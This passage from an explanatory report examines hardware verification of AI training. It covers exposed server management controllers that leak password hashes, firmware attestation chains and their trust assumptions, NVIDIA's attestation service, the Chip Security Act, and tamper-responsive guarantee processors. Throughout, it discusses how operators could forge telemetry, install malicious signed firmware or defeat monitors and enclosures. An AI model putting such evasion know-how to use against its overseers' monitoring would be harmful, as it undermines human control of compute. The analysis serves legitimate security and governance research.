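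A strong password would still protect a BMC, but Lava judged about a third of the passwords recoverable from public word lists or predictable factory formats. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 2,340 of the BMCs had a named account, such as "root", with a password from a public list. With modern GPUs, Lava could also recover HPE's unique factory passwords in under a minute and expected to recover Supermicro's in about an hour.

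GPU providers were among those affected. At one American provider whose rules allow such testing, Lava recovered the passwords of two current Supermicro servers, and both were still in the factory format. Lava stopped there and reported the problem, and the provider closed the exposure. Supermicro said it would review its password policy for future hardware.

The published totals for exposed controllers range from 15,000 to 126,151, mainly because they count different things.

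| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lava | 36,872 | Internet hosts answering IPMI on May 6, 2026, found through Shodan, a search engine for connected devices |
| Moore at Black Hat | 126,151 | All hosts that answered a scan of addresses from Shodan, including decoys, power units and console servers |
| Moore at Black Hat | 83,659 | Hosts in that scan that he identified as BMCs, whether or not they answered IPMI |
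| Moore at Black Hat | 40,634 | Hosts in that scan that answered IPMI |
| Network World on DEF CON | About 51,000 | Devices answering IPMI, from Shodan and a direct search of the older (IPv4) internet address range |
| TechRadar on Black Hat | 86,000 | Exposed BMCs; presumably much the same group as the 83,659 |
| runZero before the conferences | 15,000 | Internet-facing BMCs scanned, probably at an earlier stage |

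The last figure comes from runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, which also puts the number of BMCs on corporate networks at 125,000. Moore's final internal total was 130,448 hosts. TechRadar reports that 54% of the exposed BMCs had at least one of the flaws Moore described. His 21% is much lower because it counts only devices that were trivial to exploit.

Lava's and runZero's counts agree closely where they measured the same thing. Moore found 24,129 hosts disclosing password-derived data, about 2% fewer than Lava did. However, both relied on Shodan, so they could have missed the same hosts.

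Moore found 308,000 BMCs answering IPMI requests on the internet in 2013, according to Threatpost, six to eight times as many as the 2026 counts. The methods differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many operators took their controllers off the public internet.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals were using BMCs to get ransomware into systems by 2018, according to Moore. Lava found a ransom note on the login page of an iLO 4, though nobody has confirmed that the intruder encrypted anything. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a flaw in AMI MegaRAC to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The flaw, which has the maximum severity score of 10, lets an attacker take control of the BMC without logging in.

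The host's boot firmware has had serious flaws too. In October 2026 researchers from Anthropic and Google disclosed one that had been in EDK II for about 16 years. EDK II is open-source code that many manufacturers use to build UEFI, the standard kind of boot firmware. The flaw may let an attacker on the network run code before the operating system starts and before secure boot has checked any part of it. Root.cz's *Šestnáct let stará chyba v implementaci UEFI* gives its severity as 9.5 out of 10.

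The flaw affects only machines that boot over a network, and the attacker normally has to be close to the target on that network. ilSoftware.it's *UEFI, falla nel PXE nascosta per 16 anni* explains that administrators use network booting to set up and reinstall servers in bulk, so network booting is probably common in large clusters. The number of affected machines is unknown, and Intel knows of none among its currently supported commercial products. Harper's (2026) *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* says an exploit is in circulation but seems to mean the flaw itself. 24-ore.com's *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI*, citing Ars Technica, reports no evidence of active attacks.

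### What the figures cannot show

None of these surveys sampled frontier training clusters. Internet scans find only BMCs that are reachable from the internet, and a company guarding a valuable model has strong reasons not to expose its own. The internal figures come from an anonymized sample of runZero's customers, whose networks may be very different from those in an AI data center.

AI hardware does get exposed, though, according to another Lava study, reported in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Help Net Security, 2026). Between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing readings from over 12,000 GPUs, including some B300s, to the internet without a password. At about six GPUs per server, these were mostly small installations or parts of rented ones. The program responsible, NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, runs on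 the host, so this isn't evidence about BMC security. But hundreds of the servers had a flaw that let outsiders crash the program, which would have left the operator without readings. Voltage Park, the cloud provider with the largest group of exposed servers, said its customers had set up all of its exposed exporters.

Many of the failures are configuration mistakes, such as default passwords and public management ports, which are more the fault of the people who installed the equipment than of its design. BTW Media attributes much of the exposure to hand-offs, in which the manufacturer sets the defaults, an integrator connects the cables, the operator configures the firewall and a customer may get access to the console. But configuration explains less than half of runZero's latest figures, in which newly discovered flaws account for 18 of the 30 percentage points on internal networks and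 13 of the 21 on the internet.

The surveys also do not compare BMCs with hosts. Choosing between an agent on the host and a monitor on the BMC requires knowing which one a given attacker is more likely to defeat, and nobody has measured both on the same servers. The evidence shows that sitting below the operating system does not make a BMC safe, but it does not establish that a well-configured BMC is easier to break into than its host.

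Known attacks are a poor guide to how often attackers succeed, because the tools that normally detect intruders do not cover the BMC. No attacker is publicly known to have used a BMC to falsify monitoring data, but few people have had a reason to try, since nobody yet relies on BMC readings to verify AI training.

### How much hardening helps

Defenders reply that nobody should be able to reach a BMC from the internet. They recommend putting BMCs on a separate management network, giving each one a unique password and installing firmware updates promptly. The US National Security Agency and CISA published guidance on hardening BMCs in June 2023, and a directive that month gave federal agencies 14 days to remove exposed management interfaces. The US standards agency NIST has guidelines on protecting firmware from unauthorized changes, detecting corruption and restoring a good copy.

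Moore's list of measures is similar, but starts with turning off IPMI and using only Redfish. This removes most of the ways to break in, but not all. Twice as many internet hosts responded over Redfish as over IPMI, and Moore found flaws in Redfish too, at least one of which could be exploited without logging in.

A separate management network protects well against outside attackers, even those using flaws nobody has discovered yet, and would have prevented almost everything Lava's scan found. It does much less against someone who already controls a host, because the host can reach its BMC through a channel on the server board that bypasses the network. The operator also has to close that channel, a step Moore ranks second on his list. Otherwise, as Farmer warns, a compromised server can reach the private management network through its own BMC and may then attack the others. Moore recommends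 giving each BMC its own isolated network segment, which would contain the damage.

Attackers can also reach BMCs through management software, which has to connect to them and, in a cloud, also takes requests from customers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program for setting up physical servers, that let a user with permission to deploy a server send commands to its BMC. A firewall would not have stopped this, because Ironic is supposed to send commands to BMCs. In September 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its own software for managing such servers, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The most severe, rated 9.8, was a password or key built into the program.

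Prompt updates are necessary, but they cannot fix the password disclosure that IPMI 2.0 requires, and they came too late for flaws that runZero found before the vendors did. They also leave insecure settings in place. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service with their factory passwords, all but six of them on internal networks. Of these, 269 were running the final firmware release for iLO 4, so somebody had kept the firmware up to date without changing the password. Operators also have to know that the controllers exist, and a security executive quoted by SC Media says BMCs almost never appear in ordinary vulnerability scans or inventories.

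Together, these measures protect an operator fairly well against tenants and intruders. A frontier developer with a competent security team could probably apply all of them, which would make its BMCs much harder to attack than those in the surveys.

These hardening measures do far less for a verifier who distrusts the operator. The operator runs the management network, holds the passwords and decides when to install updates, so the verifier would have to trust the operator's word that the measures are in place. The verifier's reports also have to leave the isolated network, and each connection that lets them out must also be secured.

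## Firmware as the new root of trust

The fifth premise of the argument for moving a monitor to a lower layer was that the monitor's own code can be verified. The hardware's owner is well placed to make this premise false, because they can install any firmware that the hardware will accept. Manufacturers address this with a chain of checks that starts inside the chip at power-on and ends on the verifier's computer.

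### The attestation chain

Designs differ in detail, but the chain normally has six links.

1. Fixed code in the chip. A processor that has just received power runs a short program from read-only memory, whose contents became permanent when the factory made the chip. Nothing checks this program. The chip's designers and the factory must be honest, and the program must have no exploitable flaws, because no update can repair it.

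2. The manufacturer's key. The chip stores a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key, often in fuses. The manufacturer keeps the matching private key and signs firmware with it. Everyone who can use the private key must be honest, and the systems that store it must withstand theft, since a thief could sign firmware that every chip of that model would accept.

3. Signed firmware. Secure boot begins when the fixed code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and it continues stage by stage. The checking code must be correct, and so must the firmware itself, because a valid signature at start-up does not stop an attacker from taking over the running program a minute later. The programmers must be honest, as must the people who maintain the tools that turn source code into the finished file.

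4. Measurement. Before a stage runs, the previous stage computes its hash and adds it to a running record: new record = H(old record, H(next stage)), where H is the hash function. Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious stage cannot erase the entry that the previous stage made for it. The hash function must be sound, and every stage must measure the next one honestly. If an early stage is compromised, the later entries are worthless.

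5. The device's signature. The chip signs the record together with a fresh random number from the verifier. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe the usual arrangement. Only the root of trust can read a secret in the chip's fuses, from which it derives an identity key. The identity key endorses the key that signs reports, and the manufacturer endorses the identity key. The secret must never leak, and the manufacturer must issue certificates only to genuine chips.

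6. The verifier's comparison. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the record with reference values, which are the hashes that approved firmware should produce. Whoever publishes the reference values must be honest, and the verifier's software must work. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) adds that the verifier must be able to grant or withhold something depending on the result. If the results only go into a log that nobody reads, they do nothing for security.

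Researchers with physical access to commercial chips have also extracted attestation keys from some and defeated the boot checks on others. A skilled owner may therefore be able to break the chain of trust even if everyone else is honest.

### Why the chain ends in something unchecked

Code carries out every check in the chain, and that code needs checking too. Adding an earlier stage doesn't solve this, because a chip that checked another chip's fixed code would have fixed code of its own. The chain therefore has to end at a root of trust that no earlier stage checks. Designers usually choose a short program in read-only memory, which people can examine thoroughly before the factory makes it permanent.

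Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" why reading a program's source code may not be enough to trust the program. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions for the processor. Thompson described a compiler that adds a hidden password whenever it translates the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find this trick, so he added a second trick that makes the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both tricks into each new version of itself. He could then delete both from the compiler's source code, leaving the source code of both programs clean, and every newly compiled copy of the login program would still accept the hidden password.

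Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He also warned that malicious code gets harder to detect at lower levels of a system, down to processor microcode. Firmware is already near the bottom, so malicious code in a firmware monitor would be hard to detect.

His conclusion is a little too pessimistic. In 2005 David A. Wheeler showed how to expose such a compiler by rebuilding it with a second, independently written compiler and comparing the results. The auditor has to assume that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick, which is easier to believe than that one particular compiler contains no trick at all. But the method needs source code, and most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed. It also can't show that the factory made the circuits as designed.

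### Authentic, correct and suitable firmware

It is easy to read too much into a successful attestation, because people often confuse three properties of firmware:

- It is authentic if it is exactly the file that the manufacturer signed.
- It is correct if it does what its specification says and has no exploitable flaws.
- It is suitable if it does what the verifier wants. For a monitor, this means collecting the right evidence and giving the operator no way to suppress or falsify it.

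Attestation is evidence that firmware is authentic. Evidence that it is correct has to come from testing or, for small programs, from a formal proof. To judge whether it is suitable, someone has to read the specification with the verifier's claim in mind.

Authentic firmware can still have flaws. The BMC flaws that runZero and Eclypsium reported were in the manufacturers' own code, so a valid signature would not have prevented them.

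Firmware can also be authentic and correct but unsuitable. A BMC that gives the host full administrator rights, as OpenBMC does by default, works as specified, but a verifier who distrusts the host cannot rely on it. DOCA Argus might have no bugs and still provide no evidence about what the GPUs computed.

Correct and suitable firmware may fail an authenticity check. If an operator and a verifier agreed on a repaired version of the monitoring firmware, a chip that accepts only the manufacturer's signature would not run it without that signature.

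According to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. Auditing every version for every customer would be impossible, so the group suggests that each manufacturer undergo one audit that all its customers can use. Manufacturers could also publish the finished files, with a transparency log that prevents anyone from changing the record afterwards. The log stops an operator from secretly installing a malicious version and hiding it later, but it doesn't show that anyone has examined the software.

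A monitor built into the accelerator also depends on firmware. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) proposes small hardware counters that record how strongly each layer of a neural network responds while the model answers requests. A detector on the same chip looks for signs that someone has altered the model's weights by changing individual bits in memory. The detector identified up to 98% of cases correctly for image models and 74% to 95% for language models. These results come from a software emulation of the counters on a GPU, and nobody has yet made the chip.

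The monitor's own data takes up only a few kilobytes on the chip, so protecting it adds little overhead, and the attacks on large external memory that threaten the weights do not reach it. But trusted firmware sets the monitor's thresholds and decides which counters are active. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker compromises that firmware, BARE-AI falls back to whatever protection the underlying platform provides. They also acknowledge that a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip. Both limits would apply equally to a monitor that looked for unauthorized training.

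### When signed firmware turns out to be flawed

Firmware signatures don't expire unless the manufacturer builds in an expiry date. After a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the old version therefore still has a valid signature, and an attacker may be able to reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number on the chip, which refuses to run anything older. The minimum can only go up, often because it is recorded by burning fuses. If version 5 has a flaw, version 6 can fix it and raise the minimum to 6.

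Raising the minimum firmware version works only on chips that have installed version 6. An owner who wants to keep the flaw in version 5 can decline the update, and the chip will still accept version 5. The verifier therefore needs its own policy, such as rejecting attestations from version 5 after a certain date. Raising the minimum also carries a risk for honest operators, who can't go back if version 6 crashes their servers.

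Revocation deals with a certificate or signing key that has become untrustworthy. A verifier can consult a list of revoked certificates, provided the list is up to date and the operator cannot block access to it. A stolen signing key is harder to handle, because the thief's signatures look exactly like the manufacturer's. Revoking the key also invalidates the legitimate firmware signed with it. The manufacturer must then re-sign that firmware with a spare key, which every chip must already be able to accept.

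Recovery means returning a corrupted device to a known good state. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) assigns separate roots of trust to protection, detection and recovery. For example, a device might check its firmware at every start and restore a protected copy if the check fails. The copy must be recent enough, or recovery will bring back flaws that newer firmware had fixed.

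Recovery is especially difficult when the flaw could make a device misreport its own state. A compromised controller can report that it has installed the repair when it has not, as the iLOBleed rootkit did. The DICE standard addresses this by making the device's keys depend on its firmware: key = f(device secret, H(first firmware stage)). Code that cannot be changed computes the key and then blocks access to the secret before any firmware runs. An attacker who takes over version 5 may learn its key, but version 6 has a different hash and so a different key. The old firmware cannot produce the new key, so a verifier can confirm that the repair is in place by requesting a signature made with the new key.

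If the attacker learned the device secret itself, no update would help, because the attacker could compute every future key. An update also wouldn't help if the flaw were in the fixed code that protects the secret. In either case, the manufacturer would have to revoke the chip's certificate, and the operator would have to replace the chip.

NIST wrote its guidelines for organizations that want their own machines to work properly. A verifier also needs to trust past readings, and restoring good firmware does not correct those taken before the repair. If a monitor ran compromised firmware for three months, its log for those months is not reliable evidence.

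### What open designs add

Two projects publish designs for roots of trust. Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019, and the non-profit lowRISC manages it. OpenTitan covers a complete security chip, including the circuits, firmware and tests. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. Caliptra is a block that a manufacturer can build into a larger data-center chip, such as a processor or GPU, to measure the code the chip loads and sign reports about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend using one of the two designs in a guarantee processor.

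Open designs are most useful at the start of the chain, where anyone can check the fixed code for mistakes before a factory makes it permanent. Several manufacturers can share one design, so one audit covers them all. If the source code is published and the build always gives the same result, outsiders can also compute the expected hash themselves instead of accepting the manufacturer's reference value.

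An open design does not prove that a given chip matches it. The buyer cannot see whether the factory added a circuit, or whether the manufacturer connected the block correctly to the rest of the chip. Caliptra can measure closed firmware accurately, but the resulting hash does not reveal what the firmware does. Publishing the design also does not determine who holds the signing keys, and a GPU with an open root of trust would probably still run only firmware signed by the GPU's manufacturer.

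### Attestation on accelerators

Confidential computing began on ordinary processors, which limited its use for AI because data had to leave the protected area to reach an accelerator. Vaswani and colleagues describe IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), an early attempt to extend the protection to an accelerator made by the British company Graphcore. The experimental hardware dates from 2020, and they call it the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing. ITX used less than 1% of the chip's area and slowed standard training jobs by less than 5%.

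Its root of trust was a separate chip on the circuit board, which generated its own secret at the end of manufacturing so nobody in the factory had to handle it. Vaswani and colleagues went further than most in distrusting the supply chain. They assumed attackers controlled manufacturing and assembly once the finished design had left for the factory, including the steps that load firmware and collect requests for certificates. They still had to trust the chips' designers, the finished chip packages, the system that issues certificates and whoever publishes the latest approved firmware version.

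The prototype also relied on the firmware of a small control chip and on unprotected wiring between chips, and it did not encrypt traffic between accelerators. Vaswani and colleagues expected later versions to fix this by moving the root of trust onto the accelerator and encrypting the links. They said much work remained before ITX could become a product.

With ITX, a verifier of AI training could use attestation to check which job the accelerator was given. Graphcore's compiler decides in advance what every part of the accelerator will do and when data will move, so the finished program defines the whole calculation, and an attestation that includes the program's hash can identify the job. On a GPU, according to Vaswani and colleagues, the host's driver and other software control the work as it runs, so a user must trust them too. A verifier can infer very little about whether a GPU is training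 a model from knowing that its firmware is authentic.

NVIDIA brought confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In May 2026 NVIDIA made attestation part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. A program on the host collects measurements from each GPU, which signs them with a key that chains back to NVIDIA's root of trust. The program sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

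The host cannot forge the signed measurements, but it may be able to forge the telemetry. NVIDIA describes signatures on the firmware measurements, but not on the power, temperature and activity readings that the same program collects. If those readings are unsigned, the host could report false activity for a GPU that passes its integrity check. This kind of attestation meets only part of the hardware conditions that Rahman and Tajdari attached to their telemetry results.

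Verifying a job that uses both a processor and a GPU requires evidence about both. Intel describes an arrangement in which its own service checks the protected virtual machine on the processor and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU. A user who relies on the combined result has to trust both companies.

Extending this to large clusters has taken longer. *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (Egan, August 2025) listed what clusters of accelerators still needed from security researchers: efficient remote attestation and key management, secure links between devices, and protection for device memory. NVIDIA has since made progress on the links. In eight-GPU Hopper servers, its confidential mode protected traffic over PCIe but left NVLink unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, added NVLink encryption, and NVIDIA describes its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first system to extend confidential computing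 across a rack of 72 GPUs. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs, but its attestation covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

A frontier training run uses many racks, and a verifier would have to attest every device that could affect the result. A DGX B300 contains 23 such devices, counting its GPUs, processors, NVLink switches, network cards, DPUs and BMC. A cluster of these servers with 10,000 GPUs would have 28,750 devices to attest. If each were checked daily and one in 10,000 checks failed by mistake, there would be about three false failures a day.

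That number is tolerable if somebody can investigate each case. But Trusted Computing Group warns that large AI machines have almost no spare parts, so one wrong result could put hardware worth millions out of use. Operators will therefore want a way to override failures, but a verifier who allows overrides too readily gives a cheating operator an easy excuse.

The attestations also have to show how the devices are connected. Even if each of 10,000 GPUs passes attestation, a verifier cannot tell from those results whether they are training one model or running separate jobs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between components, so that the keys determine which chips can communicate. The same mechanism could limit how many accelerators an operator may connect. This requires protecting the network between racks as well as inside each one.

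### The manufacturer as a trusted party

NVIDIA signs its GPUs' firmware, certifies the device keys, publishes the reference values and runs the service that compares them. A verifier who made the comparison independently would still depend on NVIDIA for the rest. If NVIDIA were dishonest, or if somebody forced it to cooperate, the checks would not reveal the problem because they would all still pass.

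This dependence has an advantage for a cloud customer. Trusted Computing Group points out that the manufacturer and the cloud operator are less likely to collude when they are separate companies. They are no longer separate when a cloud provider makes its own chips. Google, for example, designs its TPU accelerators, runs them in its own data centers and trains its own models on them, so an attestation based only on Google's keys would be weak evidence about Google's training.

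There is still a good practical case for having the manufacturer write and sign monitoring firmware, because an update could install it on existing GPUs. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions and data traffic, which a monitor could use. Reusing them would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary because engineers designed the counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware interfaces.

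O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced AI chips, so few companies would have to agree to such a scheme. They also think manufacturers might benefit, because a government that could monitor exported chips might let them sell to more countries. But they caution that a government would probably need extremely high confidence in the monitoring before relaxing existing export controls.

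In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objections in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden means of access. Reber argued that any such control creates a single point of failure for hackers to exploit, and that hospitals, air traffic control and other essential services depend on NVIDIA's chips. He contrasted permanent hardware controls with optional software that customers run knowingly, such as tools for diagnosing faults and monitoring performance.

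Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them using keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and customers did not trust it. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. For a verifier, this may be the more worrying precedent, because the people being monitored could have evaded the surveillance.

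Much of NVIDIA's argument does not apply to a monitor that customers know about, that can only report, and whose code outsiders can inspect. Its concern about a single point of failure still applies, because the key that signs the monitoring firmware would become far more valuable to a spy or saboteur if governments relied on that firmware.

However, that key is already a single point of failure. A company that can sign a chip's firmware can sign a version that disables the chip, even if the chip has no kill switch today. Customers are partly protected because they decide when to install an update. A monitoring scheme that required prompt updates would close security holes faster but reduce that protection.

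By late 2026 NVIDIA had become much more willing to monitor its customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement is meant to verify the location and identity of GPUs for US export controls. NVIDIA says the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. The company will also continue to check installations in person.

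This is arguably consistent with the 2025 post, since customers know about the software, can read the source code of the part that runs on their servers, and cannot be shut down through it. According to NVIDIA, that part only reads data and does not change the host. But the software is no longer optional for the affected neoclouds. It is also an ordinary program on the host, so it does not qualify as an out-of-band monitor. A signed measurement can show that a genuine GPU responded, but it cannot by itself show where the GPU was.

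### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require something similar. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, the original bill directed the Department of Commerce to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes NVIDIA's post as apparently aimed at the bill's supporters, because the bill left open further measures, including remote kill switches. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that the bill could also benefit exporters, because better detection of smuggling could allow larger shipments to more countries.

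The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that this version did not require manufacturers to include location tracking or remote shutdown. It would have accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms and allowed the Commerce secretary to waive some rules. But Representative John Moolenaar, a supporter, says in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it implements location verification.

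Senators then attached the bill to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, predicted this in July. By November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), in The Korea Times, reported that the Senate's version included the measure. The Trump administration had not endorsed the measure by then.

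In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill, according to unnamed sources quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Act was likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. Eastland reports that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported chips' location or monitor inventories. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

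Even if the act passes, it will be a limited precedent for verifying AI training, because it concerns where chips are, and a chip in a permitted country could be training anything. If the final rules accept inventory monitoring, manufacturers may be able to comply without changing their hardware or firmware.

### Why a rival state may reject one firm's key

A US regulator can inspect NVIDIA, fine it and question its chief executive in public, as a Senate committee did in December 2026 over its compliance with export controls. A rival government has none of these powers. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 chips it had designed for the Chinese market contained backdoors. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that NVIDIA denied they did.

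The denial may well be true, but China cannot confirm it through the attestation chain. Suppose the US government secretly ordered NVIDIA to sign firmware that leaked a Chinese developer's model weights. If NVIDIA also published that firmware's hash as a reference value, the chip would pass every check. Trusted Computing Group similarly argues that when a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software, a hash that outsiders cannot interpret offers no protection.

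A rival state could also fear that monitoring firmware under a foreign company's control might disable its data centers during a crisis or falsely report a violation. The possibility of a false report matters even if one never occurs, because a state that had broken an agreement could blame the firmware.

Ansari argues that treaty verification hardware may only need to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than make it impossible. This is a more realistic goal against an operator who has physical access to the hardware. Tamper evidence does not protect against a dishonest manufacturer, who can change the firmware with a valid signature and leave every seal intact.

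The United States would have the same objection to Chinese accelerators. An agreement with China would have to cover chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei, and American inspectors would have little reason to accept an attestation that depended entirely on Huawei's key.

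## Designs that shrink or divide what must be trusted

If a state will not accept a monitor that depends on one foreign company's key, designers can make the trusted part small and open enough for both sides to audit, or combine several parts so that no single one determines the result. Most of the detailed proposals do some of both.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a combination called a flexHEG. The processor would sign statements about the chip's work, for example that training a model took less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. The design would be open source, and all parties to an agreement would monitor the supply chain.

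The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the chip it watches because it needs to check only a sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to repeat the work of one streaming multiprocessor, the basic compute unit of an NVIDIA GPU. A Blackwell GPU has 192 of these, so the guarantee processor would need about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power.

In the method Petrie and Aarne favor, the host or the accelerator declares each operation as it happens, including which blocks of memory the operation changes. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the operations and compares the results. Together, the declarations form a record of the whole calculation, which a program can use to count operations or to tell whether the chip is training a model. Petrie and Aarne say the method still needs significant research. One question they leave open is how easily an attacker who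 can falsify the processor's memory reads could falsify the whole record.

A guarantee processor can also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block the chip unless the operator installs a firmware update every three months or so. Depending on the configuration, updates could need approval from the owner alone or from several states. Requiring several states to sign would remove the dependence on a single manufacturer's key, but any of those states could then stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which the chip would keep running at reduced speed. If that fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the operator's cooperation.

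### The enclosure

The guarantee processor is little use if the owner can cut its wires. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that someone has opened it, which is enough when the claim is about past use and an inspector will later examine the enclosure. It does not stop an owner who no longer cares about getting caught, so a promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before an intruder can bypass the checks.

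Designers can detect an intrusion by embedding a mesh of fine wire in the enclosure's walls and measuring its resistance, which changes if somebody cuts the mesh. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that sends a radio signal inside the case and raises an alarm if the response differs too much from a reference. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one radio prototype had used only metallic probes. A device can also derive its secret key from the enclosure's electrical properties, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

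When the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its keys and, if the owner or an agreement requires it, destroys the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors discharge into the chip and burn out its circuits. Engineers could add these to existing accelerators.
- Thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches inside the chip close permanently and leave it unable to work. The chip's designer has to build them in.
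- A reactive material on the chip's surface ignites. This is the most experimental of the three.

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A software flaw in the guarantee processor could then stop a cluster from working but could not physically destroy it through the tamper response.

Heat and maintenance make AI chips harder to seal in an enclosure than the small security devices that are sealed this way today. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 W, so either air or liquid has to flow through the enclosure, or the heat has to pass through its walls. Larger enclosures are easier to design but contain more parts that can fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses Meta's figures for training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours.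 At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about every 29 days, and a single sealed GPU about every six years. Not every failure would require opening the enclosure, but a rack would need spare GPUs inside it.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four security devices on the market, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating for physical protection under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because a cheater would have to open thousands of enclosures for a large training run, and one clumsy attempt could reveal the effort.

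### The interlock

A guarantee processor that only requests readings from other components can receive false ones. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) includes an early version of a remedy, in which instructions must pass through the compliance processor before the accelerator can load them. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. All data and instructions must pass through it to enter the accelerator, so it can record or block any of them. The verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes it easier to use the same interlock with chips from different companies, including companies the verifier distrusts.

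The interlock could also provide the encrypted links that O'Gara and colleagues suggest for limiting the size of a cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's over PCIe, 3% over NVLink and 11% between the GPU and its memory. An interlock closer to the chip would therefore need more computing power for encryption, though it would monitor more of the chip's traffic. Dedicated encryption hardware, which many network cards already have, could reduce this overhead.

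Ansari raises two objections to this design. Concentrating enforcement in one processor makes enforcement easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. And no published work has measured how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through that processor.

### How soon flexHEGs could be ready

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. The range adds their rough guess for design time to the time older chips stay useful. A manufacturer that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034. They aimed for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centers planned for the rest of the decade. They think a retrofitted version could be ready in two to four years if it proves easy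 to integrate.

They estimate that developing a retrofittable system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects total at least 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. They suggest, as a rough guide, that operators would tolerate a 1–2% increase in costs in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support.

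The public evidence of working prototypes is thin:

- Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. It makes its measurements from outside and does not sit on the data path.
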